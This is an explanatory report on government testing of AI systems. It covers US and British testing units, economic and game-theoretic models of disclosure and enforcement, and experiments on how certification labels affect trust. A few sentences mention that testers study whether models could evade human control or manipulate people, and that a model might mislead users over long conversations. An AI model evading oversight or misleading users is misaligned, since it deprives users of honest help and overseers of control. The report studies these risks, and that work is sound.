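# Government testing of AI systems: its effects on transparency, safety and public trust

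## What government testing of AI is and what it is meant to achieve

Government testing of AI means that a public body's own staff measure how well an AI system performs or what risks it carries. They might run a face recognition algorithm over millions of photographs and count the mismatches, or spend days trying to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack. Government rules that require companies to test their own products are a different policy. The United States has tested face recognition algorithms since 2000. More recently, the United States and Britain have set up units to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), often before the public can use them.

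Officials tend to promise several benefits at once from government testing of AI. The British government proposed four guardrails for an international agreement on AI in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a news release from the Prime Minister's Office. The guardrails were that people should keep control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. In the same release, the government offered companies its testing unit's help with evaluating their models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, tied independence to trust more directly, writing in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that independence is crucial if the public is to keep trusting the results of evaluations. The only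 footnote to that sentence cites a comment from Trail of Bits, a security company.

Supporters of government testing usually argue that tests by an independent public body make AI more transparent, safer and more trusted. Evidence for one of these three claims often doesn't support the other two.

Transparency here means that outsiders can get accurate, usable information about how a system performs and how its performance was measured. It is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can read what the testers publish and judge whether a buyer could have learned it elsewhere and could use it. Safety is harder to check because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British unit with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release,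 which is good evidence that the tests find flaws. Whether anyone is safer depends on what the developers then did, and on whether they would have caught the same flaws themselves. Checking claims about trust requires surveys and experiments on people, and even a large rise in trust does not show that the system deserves it.

Transparency, safety and public trust can also change independently. If a tester privately reports a flaw to the developer, who then fixes it, the system becomes safer but the public learns nothing new. Publishing a report with many bad results makes a system more transparent but will probably make people trust it less, quite possibly with good reason. A minister who announces that the government "has tested" a model may raise trust without changing transparency or safety.

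### The chain from a test to public trust

A test can deliver everything its supporters promise only if every step in a series succeeds. Someone has to run the test, and it has to find something true. The tester has to publish the finding, and developers, buyers or regulators have to act on it. The public then has to learn of it and adjust its trust. A hypothetical case shows how each step can fail.

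A welfare office wants software to read the payslips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters that claimants send in, and to copy the figures into its database. The vendor advertises 99% accuracy. Each month the office receives 10,000 documents, of which 8,000 are typed pages and 2,000 are phone photographs of handwriting. A public laboratory offers to test the software.

The vendor may refuse to provide its system, which prevents the test, or it may provide last year's version, in which case the office tests a product it isn't buying.

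Suppose the laboratory gets the current version. If it tests the software on public pages that the vendor used for training, the score will be high but poor evidence of how well the software reads new pages. The laboratory therefore uses sequestered test data, which developers never see. It finds 99% accuracy on typed pages and 91% on photographed handwriting. For this office, that means 80 misread typed pages and 180 misread photographs a month, or 97.4% accuracy overall. The photographs make up a fifth of the documents but more than two thirds of the errors. If the laboratory had tested only typed pages, it would have correctly confirmed the vendor's 99% figure, but the result would have misled the office about the software's accuracy on its full mix of documents.

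The next step is publication. If only the vendor sees the results, it may improve its product, but the office buys it without knowing how it performed. If the laboratory publishes the 97.4% without the breakdown, the office can't tell which claimants will suffer from the errors. NTIA said of audits in general that readers need to know their scope and method to understand, compare or believe the results.

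Someone then has to act on the result. The office could have a clerk check every photographed page, the vendor could retrain the software, and a regulator could forbid automatic refusals that rest on handwritten documents. But if the office signed the contract a month earlier and changes nothing, the test will not have helped claimants, even though it was accurate and public.

The last link is how claimants respond to the test result. Someone who sends typed payslips now has grounds to rely on the system, and someone who photographs a handwritten letter has grounds to ask for a human check. This link fails if claimants never hear of the result, can't understand it, or hear only that the software is "government-tested".

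### Trust, trustworthiness and the right amount of each

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution whose conduct they cannot check. Trustworthiness is whatever would justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that public debate confuses the two.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, O'Neill rejected the common view that a good auditor is one who increases trust. Nobody can produce trust directly, because the other party decides whether to give it, and it benefits the giver only if the recipient deserves it. Savers trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while parents who mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine exposed children to measles. More trust would have made the first case worse and the second better, so the total amount of trust is the wrong thing to aim at. In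 a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." A shorter name for this is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with trustworthiness.

This makes it hard to measure a test's success with a poll. If a pollster asked the welfare office's claimants whether they trusted the new software, before and after the laboratory published its results, average trust might well drop, because people who send handwritten letters would have learned a reason to trust it less. On O'Neill's view, that drop would be a sign that the test had worked. She was dismissive of trust polls for a related reason. They record attitudes towards whole categories, such as bankers or journalists, which people can hold without any evidence, but a person needs to judge a particular case. The British release's fourth guardrail,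 public confidence, therefore looks odd, since confidence might result from the other three if they work and people can see them working.

O'Neill argued that it is difficult to judge trustworthiness from outside, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. People look instead for indirect signs of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, and audit is an organised way of collecting them. In her account, any system of accountability should give the people under scrutiny a reason to behave better and give everyone else evidence they can use. A system can achieve the first aim and fail at the second. Her example is the medical consent form, which even a perfectly trustworthy doctor must give to a patient who cannot understand it. Simplifying the evidence has drawbacks too, as with school league tables that treat a top mark in any subject as equivalent to a top mark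 in any other.

O'Neill went further and said that public trust had fallen during two or three decades of ever stricter accountability. This part of her argument is weaker because it rests on a correlation over a period when much else happened, and she granted that real malpractice explains some of the decline. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more checking leads to more trust. Another reason is her remark in *A Point of View*, an essay for the BBC, that many people will never find the information an institution publishes, will find it obscure, or won't know whether to believe it.

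A member of the public who cannot check an AI system usually cannot check the laboratory that tests it either, and more testing does not solve this problem. O'Neill argued in the 2002 Reith Lectures (extracts published by the University of Cambridge) that the old question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, and that people need trust precisely because every guarantee is incomplete. With a government test, people therefore have to trust the tester instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the tester is more trustworthy. This is why the tester's independence from the developer and from political direction matters so much when it chooses tests, reaches findings and publishes them.

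### When a test carries information

A test is informative if good systems pass it much more often than bad ones. The result should then change what people believe about a system, by an amount they can calculate with Bayes' theorem.

In the welfare office example, suppose the laboratory sets its pass mark at 95% on typed pages and every product on the market passes. The result then doesn't help the office choose between products. A harder test may not help either, because the office would learn just as little if every product failed. The laboratory needs a task on which better products score higher than worse ones, which in this example is reading photographed handwriting.

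A test is performative if somebody presents it as assurance even though good and bad systems pass it about equally often, or its result changes nothing. Trying out a new measurement isn't performative if the researchers say openly that they don't yet know what it shows, but it becomes performative when a minister or a salesman cites it as proof of safety. A single test can also be informative on one question and performative on another. The laboratory's accuracy figures are useful, but they don't show whether the software leaks doctors' letters, so the test would be performative if a vendor used those figures to reassure claimants about privacy.

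Tests can also become less reliable over time. O'Neill complained that tick-box measures leave people "watching the boxes and not the patient", and that some school assessments carry such strong incentives that they distort the teaching they are supposed to measure. A vendor that tunes its software to the laboratory's pass mark can similarly undermine a test that used to work.

### What government testing is not

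The companies that build AI do most of the testing. Their staff have access to the model, the training data and the engineers, and NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. Internal evaluations can also be franker because they are private. BSA, a software trade group, told the agency that requiring companies to publish their results would make them look less hard for problems. The objection to relying on self-tests is that a company may go easy on itself.

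In an audit, an outside party checks a system or a company against stated criteria. Auditors may run the system themselves or only read documents and interview staff. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) distinguishes "black box" audits, which outsiders carry out without the company's help, from "white box" audits, which involve substantial access to the model. Audits done by private firms are called private auditing, which supporters defend on grounds of speed and expertise.

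A certification label is a mark telling users that a system has met a set standard. It is easy to read but leaves out nearly all the detail in the test results. A label on the welfare office's software, for example, would show a single tick in place of the 99% and the 91%. A licence is a legal permission that is required to sell or use a product. A licensing authority may base its decision on a government test, a company's own test or only paperwork, and a government laboratory can test systems for decades without any power to license them.

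In car safety, a single agency, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). American policy on frontier AI is much looser. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 cover internal evaluations, external audits and oversight by company boards, none of which is a government test.

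### NIST, CAISI and UK AISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. Its work includes testing face recognition algorithms, which developers submit voluntarily. NIST's staff run the algorithms on photographs that the developers never see. NIST is not a regulator and cannot take a product off the market.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the NIST unit that tests frontier models. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after an executive order replaced the word "artificial" in official usage. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page says the unit's mission is to evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly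 in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses. The mission also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual task for a neutral tester. Companies participate voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. ABC News put the unit's budget at $10 million a year and reported in November 2026 that the unit had stopped publishing its research.

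Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It changed its name in February 2025, when the government gave it a stronger focus on security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). It is part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. It tests models before their public release (pre-deployment testing) and again after launch. Its staff study how far models can help with cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold, whether they could evade human control and how they might manipulate people.

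In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister compared UK AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833 (Narayan, 2026). The inspectorate was set up, with four inspectors for thousands of mills, because Parliament's earlier factory laws had achieved little without people able to enforce them. The comparison is fair as far as expertise goes, but the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the effect of this in September 2026, when the White House asked the American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

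## What economic and game-theoretic models predict

Economists developed models of tests and certificates long before there was interest in testing AI, mostly for second-hand cars, hospitals and bonds. Many of their findings apply to AI, but some of their assumptions don't.

### How far a pass should move belief

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a system is good once it has passed a test:

P(good | pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

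Here p is the share of tested systems that are good, s is the rate at which good systems pass, and f is the rate at which bad ones pass.

Suppose 70% of systems are good and 95% of the good ones pass. If 20% of the bad ones also pass, then out of 1,000 systems, 665 good ones and 60 bad ones pass. A system that passes is good with probability 665/725, or about 0.92, so a buyer who started at 0.7 has learned a lot. If 90% of the bad systems pass instead, 270 bad ones pass and the probability drops to 665/935, or about 0.71, so the buyer has learned almost nothing.

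*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines a signal as neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth. Such a signal doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

The public can't observe f, and the overall pass rate isn't enough to estimate it. That rate is 72.5% for the strict test above and 93.5% for the lax one, but the strict test would also pass 93.5% of systems if 98% of them were good. A high pass rate may therefore mean that the test is lax or that most systems are good, and telling which requires testing some systems already known to be bad. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes a similar check on American car exhaust inspectors, some of whom attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Many motor vehicle departments test these inspectors anonymously.

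Most people have to judge the tester instead. Someone who thinks a tester is equally likely to be strict or lax should raise their confidence in a system from 70% to about 80% after it passes. They should also lower their estimate of the chance that the tester is strict from 50% to about 44%, because lax testers pass more systems.

### Why firms might publish everything voluntarily

A public tester would add little if developers revealed the quality of their systems anyway, and there is a well-known argument that we should expect them to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about the number, because buyers can count them later, but can be vague or say nothing.

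A buyer who sees a box labelled "at least six apples" can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can take any vague label to mean the lowest number it allows, and can infer that a box with no label is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

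When there are many firms, the best one discloses to stand out. Buyers then lower their estimate of the firms that are still silent, so the best of those gains by disclosing too, and this continues until only the worst firm is silent. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman's version is more surprising because it applies even to a monopolist.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and a buyer who assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. If the AI market worked this way, governments would only need to punish lies, because staying silent about a test would hurt a developer as much as publishing a failure.

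AI doesn't fit several of these assumptions. One is that buyers can easily check a seller's claims afterwards. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" is much closer to the doctor's claim. Buyers also can't assume that the claims are true. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a catalogue of 43 questionable research practices that misrepresent what AI systems can do but fall short of outright misconduct.

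Sellers also have to know their own quality, and AI developers know theirs only in part. Developers had presumably missed at least some of the vulnerabilities that UK AISI found before release. This partial knowledge lets a developer with bad results hide them by staying silent. In the example in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, tests are occasionally inconclusive, so buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has a bad result or no clear result.

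Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. A developer with forty benchmark scores and room for ten in a launch announcement will show the best ten, and a careful reader can conclude only that the other thirty are no better than the worst of the ten. Even Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and outsiders can rarely verify such a statement from an AI company.

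Dranove and Jin list more assumptions: quality must lie on a single scale, all buyers must want the same thing, and buyers must know how good products are in general. The first two are far from true of general-purpose AI models. Dranove and Jin also discuss cigarettes, where even the makers of less harmful brands kept quiet because any disclosure would have reminded customers that all cigarettes were dangerous. AI companies could plausibly be in the same position on the worst risks.

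Unravelling often fails in much simpler markets too. Dranove and Jin report that many makers of high-fat salad dressing withheld the fat content until a law required them to print it, although fat is cheap to measure and the number is easy to understand. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, disclosed their quality through the industry's accrediting body. Some had their quality measured and then told the accreditor not to publish the results, so cost can't be the main explanation.

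*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines all the reasons for silence into a single cost (or benefit) of disclosure that only the firm observes. It finds that buyers' uncertainty about this cost can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically. A developer that publishes its model's failures is therefore not necessarily behaving irrationally or altruistically, but this result is no reason to expect every developer to publish them.

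Dranove and Jin cite models in which a firm that must disclose all its findings investigates less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. BSA told NTIA that mandatory disclosure could have the same effect on AI evaluations. Government testing avoids at least this problem, because the tester decides what to look for.

### What a certifier gains by revealing little

A tester's own interests can affect what it discloses. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a profit-seeking certifier with no competitors. In the class of markets the paper covers, the certifier chooses to reveal only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

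In a hypothetical market, for example, products are worth between £0 and £100 to buyers, with values spread evenly, and only the sellers know what each product is worth. A certifier sells a "certified" label for any product that isn't worthless. Buyers value a labelled product at the average, £50, and assume that an unlabelled one is worthless, so every seller will pay up to £50 for the label.

If the certifier publishes exact scores instead, sellers of poor products stop applying, and buyers stop treating unlabelled products as worthless. The most profitable fee falls to £25, and only the better half of sellers pay it. The certifier earns £12.50 per product on the market, a quarter of what it made from the vague label. Buyers learned almost nothing from the vague label because almost every product got one.

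*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that vagueness has one advantage, since nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But the paper adds that when sellers can choose the quality of their products, the certifier has to reveal information to give them an incentive to improve. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier does raise quality in that setting, though to a lower level than fully informed buyers would get.

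Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation, but later work in Dranove and Jin's review reached much less favorable conclusions. Sellers can shop around for a favorable rating and publish only that one, which biases the published ratings even if every agency is honest. A good reputation doesn't reliably keep a certifier honest, because one that has earned buyers' trust can later exploit that trust for profit. Requiring certifiers to disclose their conflicts of interest can backfire, since consumers discount the advice too little and the advisers feel freer to exaggerate.

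A government tester doesn't depend on income from selling certificates, so Lizzeri's motive for vagueness mostly disappears, but public testers still won't necessarily publish everything. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. The Energy Department's Energy Star is voluntary and indicates only that a product meets a standard. The Federal Trade Commission's EnergyGuide is mandatory for large appliances and gives the exact energy use and expected cost. Neither agency is after profit, so the labels probably differ because a voluntary scheme needs companies to sign up. A maker of mediocre fridges may well apply for a label that shows only a pass, but it won't volunteer for a number that puts it below its rivals.

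CAISI and UK AISI are closer to Energy Star in this respect, since a developer that dislikes what they publish can decline to take part next time. They depend on developers for access, much as Lizzeri's certifier depends on sellers for its fee. Officials may also want to please ministers or protect their job prospects. Dranove and Jin note that stock analysts can slant their work to help their careers even when they take no money from the companies they cover. A public tester is better placed than a commercial monopolist, but how much better depends on whether it can compel access and whether it controls its own publications.

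### Effort moves to what the test measures

Even if a tester publishes honest, detailed results, developers will work on whatever the tests measure, perhaps at the expense of everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem for employees, using as their running example a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills in the exam.

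In the model, a worker splits effort between tasks and the employer pays according to a noisy measure of each one. With two tasks, and a cost that depends only on the total effort, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the rates of pay for each task and C is the cost of effort. An hour is equally tiring wherever the worker spends it, so it goes to the task that pays more. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, then a₂ is zero, and even a small bonus on the first task pulls all the effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on the others that compete with it. In some cases a flat wage is best, provided people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

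A good score on a government test brings a developer sales and goodwill. The test might measure how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not whether the same model misleads its users over a long conversation. The more customers care about the published score, the more sales and goodwill a developer gives up by having engineers work on those conversations instead. Keeping the test data secret doesn't solve this, because developers still know what the test measures.

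The extreme version depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same hours. Some safety work probably improves a model both on the test and off it, which would reduce or eliminate the damage. Still, field studies in other industries have found firms shifting effort towards published measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests measuring more things, attaching smaller rewards and penalties to any single score, or restricting harmful conduct directly where performance is hard to measure.

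### A game of users, developers and regulators

The models so far leave out the tester's own decision about whether to do the job properly. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) focuses on that decision. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players needn't be fully rational. They try a strategy and tend to copy others in their own group who are doing better.

Each round brings together one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts the AI system and adopts it or stays away. The developer builds a safe system, at an extra cost c_P, or an unsafe one. The regulator makes and enforces rules, at a cost c_R, or shirks. If the user adopts, the payoffs are:

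| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Safe | Shirks | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Unsafe | Enforces | ε·b_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Unsafe | Shirks | ε·b_U | b_P | b_R |

The user's benefit from safe AI is b_U, and ε is the fraction of it that remains when the AI is unsafe. A negative ε means unsafe AI does more harm than good. The developer earns b_P from a sale and pays a penalty u if a regulator catches it. The regulator receives funding b_R, and punishing a developer costs it v. If the user doesn't use the AI, nobody receives any income, but the developer and regulator still bear the costs of their actions.

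Regulators pay to enforce and get nothing back, whatever users and developers do, so those who don't enforce always do better and the others copy them. Developers gain from being safe only when u·x·z is greater than c_P, where x is the share of users who adopt and z is the share of regulators who enforce. Once z has fallen to zero, no penalty is big enough to make safety worthwhile for developers. All users then end up with unsafe AI if that is better for them than having none; otherwise, nobody uses AI.

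This bleak result follows quite directly from assuming that regulators gain nothing by doing their job. Alalawi and colleagues justify the assumption partly by pointing to governments that delegate enforcement to private audit firms, which have profits to consider. The assumption fits a public laboratory less well.

The first of two attempted repairs rewards regulators for every unsafe developer they catch. In one set of simulations, the penalty was 1.5, the reward after punishment costs was also 1.5, and safety and enforcement each cost 0.5. If all users adopt, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators then have nobody to catch and enforce less, and unsafe developers return. This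 is probably a reason to be cautious about judging a testing unit by the number of flaws it finds.

The second repair works better. Users learn each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if that reputation is good, so a regulator that shirks loses its funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, enforcement pays even when every developer is already safe, as long as more than an eighth of users adopt this way. The cycle stops, and trust and compliance can last. If enforcement costs 5 instead, a regulator facing only safe developers loses money by enforcing even if every user adopts. With high rewards for catching offenders, safe development then appears only part of the time, and if unsafe AI is harmful, safe development never appears. Because testing frontier models is expensive, Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity, citing the British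 institute as an example.

The model's penalty, u, and its assumption that users know which regulators are good both matter a great deal for government testing. UK AISI and CAISI don't fine anyone, so u has to come from customers who leave or from other agencies that act on the findings. If nobody outside the company sees the findings, u is close to zero and so is the incentive to comply. The assumption about users amounts to them knowing f, which the public can't see.

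### Users who check for themselves

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, extended this line of work by letting users and developers interact repeatedly. They define trust as checking less often, which seems closer to ordinary usage than treating every purchase as an act of trust. Some users in the model adopt without checking, some never adopt, and others check, which lowers their payoff, and leave if they find unsafe behaviour. One type checks constantly at first, then only occasionally after the developer has behaved well for several rounds.

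One model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everybody uses, and safe AI that everybody uses. The third occurs only if the penalty for unsafe systems is larger than the cost of safety and checking is cheap enough that users keep doing it at least occasionally.

Both are necessary because users stop checking once every developer is safe. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round, safety costs 1, the penalty is only 0.5 and the relationship lasts ten rounds. Against users who check, an unsafe developer makes one sale and averages 0.35 a round, compared with 3 for a safe one, so developers choose safety. Once they all do, checking is wasted effort, and users who trust blindly do slightly better, so others copy them. Against blind users, an unsafe developer makes 3.5 a round, which is more than a safe one makes, so developers abandon safety.

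This is probably the most encouraging of the models for government testing, because a public test that people can easily look up and understand reduces the effort of checking. However, Bashir and colleagues treat the penalty as fixed and don't model the regulator as a player, so they assume the enforcement that Alalawi and colleagues found hard to sustain.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to include the media, which could in principle provide the information about reputations that discerning users need. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), agents built on language models play the regulation game.

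### What the models cannot establish

None of these models uses real-world measurements. The parameter values in the simulations, such as 4 and 0.5, are illustrative, and nobody has estimated what fraction of users would abandon an AI product because its regulator had a poor reputation. If the true figure is 2%, the most hopeful result in *Trust AI Regulation?* doesn't apply, because it requires more than an eighth of users to leave even when enforcement is cheap. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In their model, users can't choose between products, developers can't move to a country with laxer rules, and the race between AI companies is mostly missing. They call for real-world tests of their predictions.

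Better mathematics won't close this gap. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a model of AI adoption under audits, comes with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and it lists which results still rest on an unproved hypothesis. This careful approach ensures that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real buyers, auditors and developers behave as assumed. The example of the salad dressing makers shows that a model can mispredict what companies do even when its proof is valid.

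The models are more useful for ruling out claims. Anyone who claims that testing must increase trust, or that the market will reveal everything without testing, has to explain which of these arguments fails and why. The models can't show how large any of the effects are, or whether people who hear that a system passed a government test ask about f at all.

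## Experiments on whether people trust tested AI more

Researchers in psychology, marketing and medicine have studied how people react when they learn that an AI system has passed a check. In a typical experiment, some participants read that a system has a certification label or official approval, others read about the same system without it, and everyone rates how much they would trust it. Those who read about the label or approval usually report more trust. But they hardly ever learn what share of bad systems pass, so their higher trust doesn't show that they judged the test well.

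Most of these experiments concern labels and regulatory approval, not results from a government laboratory. They are still relevant to government testing, because people who hear about a government test will probably learn little more than they would from a label.

### How much a label raises trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used an existing label, a Swiss non-profit foundation's Digital Trust Label. To get the label, companies must pass an audit on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the census by age and gender.

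Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendation, route planning or price comparison) and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the label, answered questions about it, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 and 5 points respectively. These effects are small to medium by the usual statistical standards. The change in trust varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the high-stakes uses, twice the average change.

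The survey had no control group, so some of the rise might have happened without a label. Between the two ratings, the questionnaire asked whether a label would make participants more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample but had no part in the design or analysis.

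Interviewees felt that the label addressed their worries about how companies store and share data, but not about whether the AI gives correct answers. One wanted a criterion showing that a system had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 said that the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". In the survey, 81% preferred AI with a label but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns about AI, which suggests that many people want a label even if it doesn't address their concerns.

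De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Black Boxes* by randomly assigning participants to see a label or not. All participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides which applicants get an interview. On seven-point scales, they rated how competent (cognitive trust) and how honest and caring (affective trust) it seemed, and whether they would use such a system.

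For their first experiment, the researchers recruited 128 participants through social media and direct messages. This convenience sample had an average age of 28, and about two thirds of participants lived in Germany, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. The label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points, affective trust by 0.84 and intention to use by 1.10.

They recruited 232 people in the same way for a second experiment. This time the simple label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as in the first experiment. Such a large difference for the same label on the same system is a reason not to put much weight on the exact figures. The second experiment also tested a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group. This label raised cognitive trust by about half a point more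 than the simple one, although it gave no information on how well MyJob had met any of the requirements.

The third experiment had a much better sample: 846 people from the survey platform Prolific, with quotas to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. People who saw a system with the detailed label gave it 5.06 for cognitive trust and 4.04 for intention to use, compared with 4.27 and 3.40 from those who saw it without the label. The label had about the same effect for the hiring system as for a music recommender. Scharowski and colleagues had found a bigger effect for high-stakes uses, but their low-stakes ratings started much higher and so had less room to rise.

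De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat a label as a general sign of credibility and assume that the certifier has dealt with whatever risks a particular use carries. If so, people might take a chatbot's pass on a government cybersecurity test as evidence that it gives sound medical advice.

### What a label does to systems without one

The British participants each rated two systems. One group saw a labelled system and an unlabelled one, while the other saw two unlabelled systems. The group that saw a label rated the unlabelled system 3.92 for cognitive trust, while the other group rated the same system 4.21. Intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 against 3.32. Affective trust was lower by a smaller amount, and that difference could be due to chance.

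De Almeida and colleagues call this a negative spillover. The loss is smaller than the labelled system's gain, but in most markets unlabelled products would outnumber labelled ones. If every labelled product gained 0.79 points of cognitive trust and every other product lost 0.29, average trust would fall if fewer than about 27% of products had a label.

Such a fall might be justified, but a missing AI label is harder to interpret than a missing label in Grossman's market for boxes of apples, where buyers were right to assume the worst. A company without a voluntary AI label may have failed the audit, been unable to afford one, or never applied. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, the public can't tell a system that failed from one that nobody has audited. The same could happen with frontier models if people came to see government tests as normal, since a small developer might lose trust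 only because no agency had tested its model yet. A public register that listed failed and untested systems separately would largely solve this.

There are two reasons to be careful with the spillover result. Participants read a statement that the unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", but real products seldom advertise this, so shoppers may not notice a missing label. The paper also reports that half the participants saw the two systems in reverse order, and that order made no significant difference to the results. If the label stayed with the same system, these participants rated the unlabelled one before they had seen any label, so it is unclear what lowered their trust.

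### Whether it matters who certifies

Label experiments usually keep the certifier the same, but *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2023) compared four. The participants were 404 British adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each was told about one certifier: the government, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial firm, or the company itself, declaring that it met an industry standard. All were told that the certifier would test AI against the same international standards. They then rated their approval of that certifier from 1 to 7 for eight uses of AI, two in each of four areas.

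| Area | Government | NGO | Commercial firm | Company itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social (housing, pensions) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Safety (policing, cameras) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Health (scans, outbreaks) | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Finance (mortgages, insurance) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| All eight uses | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Government came first in every area. Overall, its lead over commercial firms and self-declaration was statistically significant, but its lead over NGOs wasn't. When Blösser and Weihrauch looked at each area separately, they found significant differences only in safety and health. They chose Britain as a hard case because the British trust their government less than other Europeans do, so the result may understate support for government certification elsewhere.

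These ratings measure approval of a certifier, and a person can approve of the government as certifier while still distrusting the AI. The ratings also don't show that participants understood independence. Participants rated the commercial auditor and the company vouching for itself almost identically, although only the auditor is an outsider. Blösser and Weihrauch had suggested that people might prefer an outside body for predictive policing, where the government would be checking its own police, but the government's rating there was 5.2, among its highest.

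People may notice differences between certifiers mainly when they can compare them. In a pilot study, Blösser and Weihrauch asked each of 302 participants to rate every type of certifier, and the differences between certifiers were larger than in the main study, where each person saw only one type.

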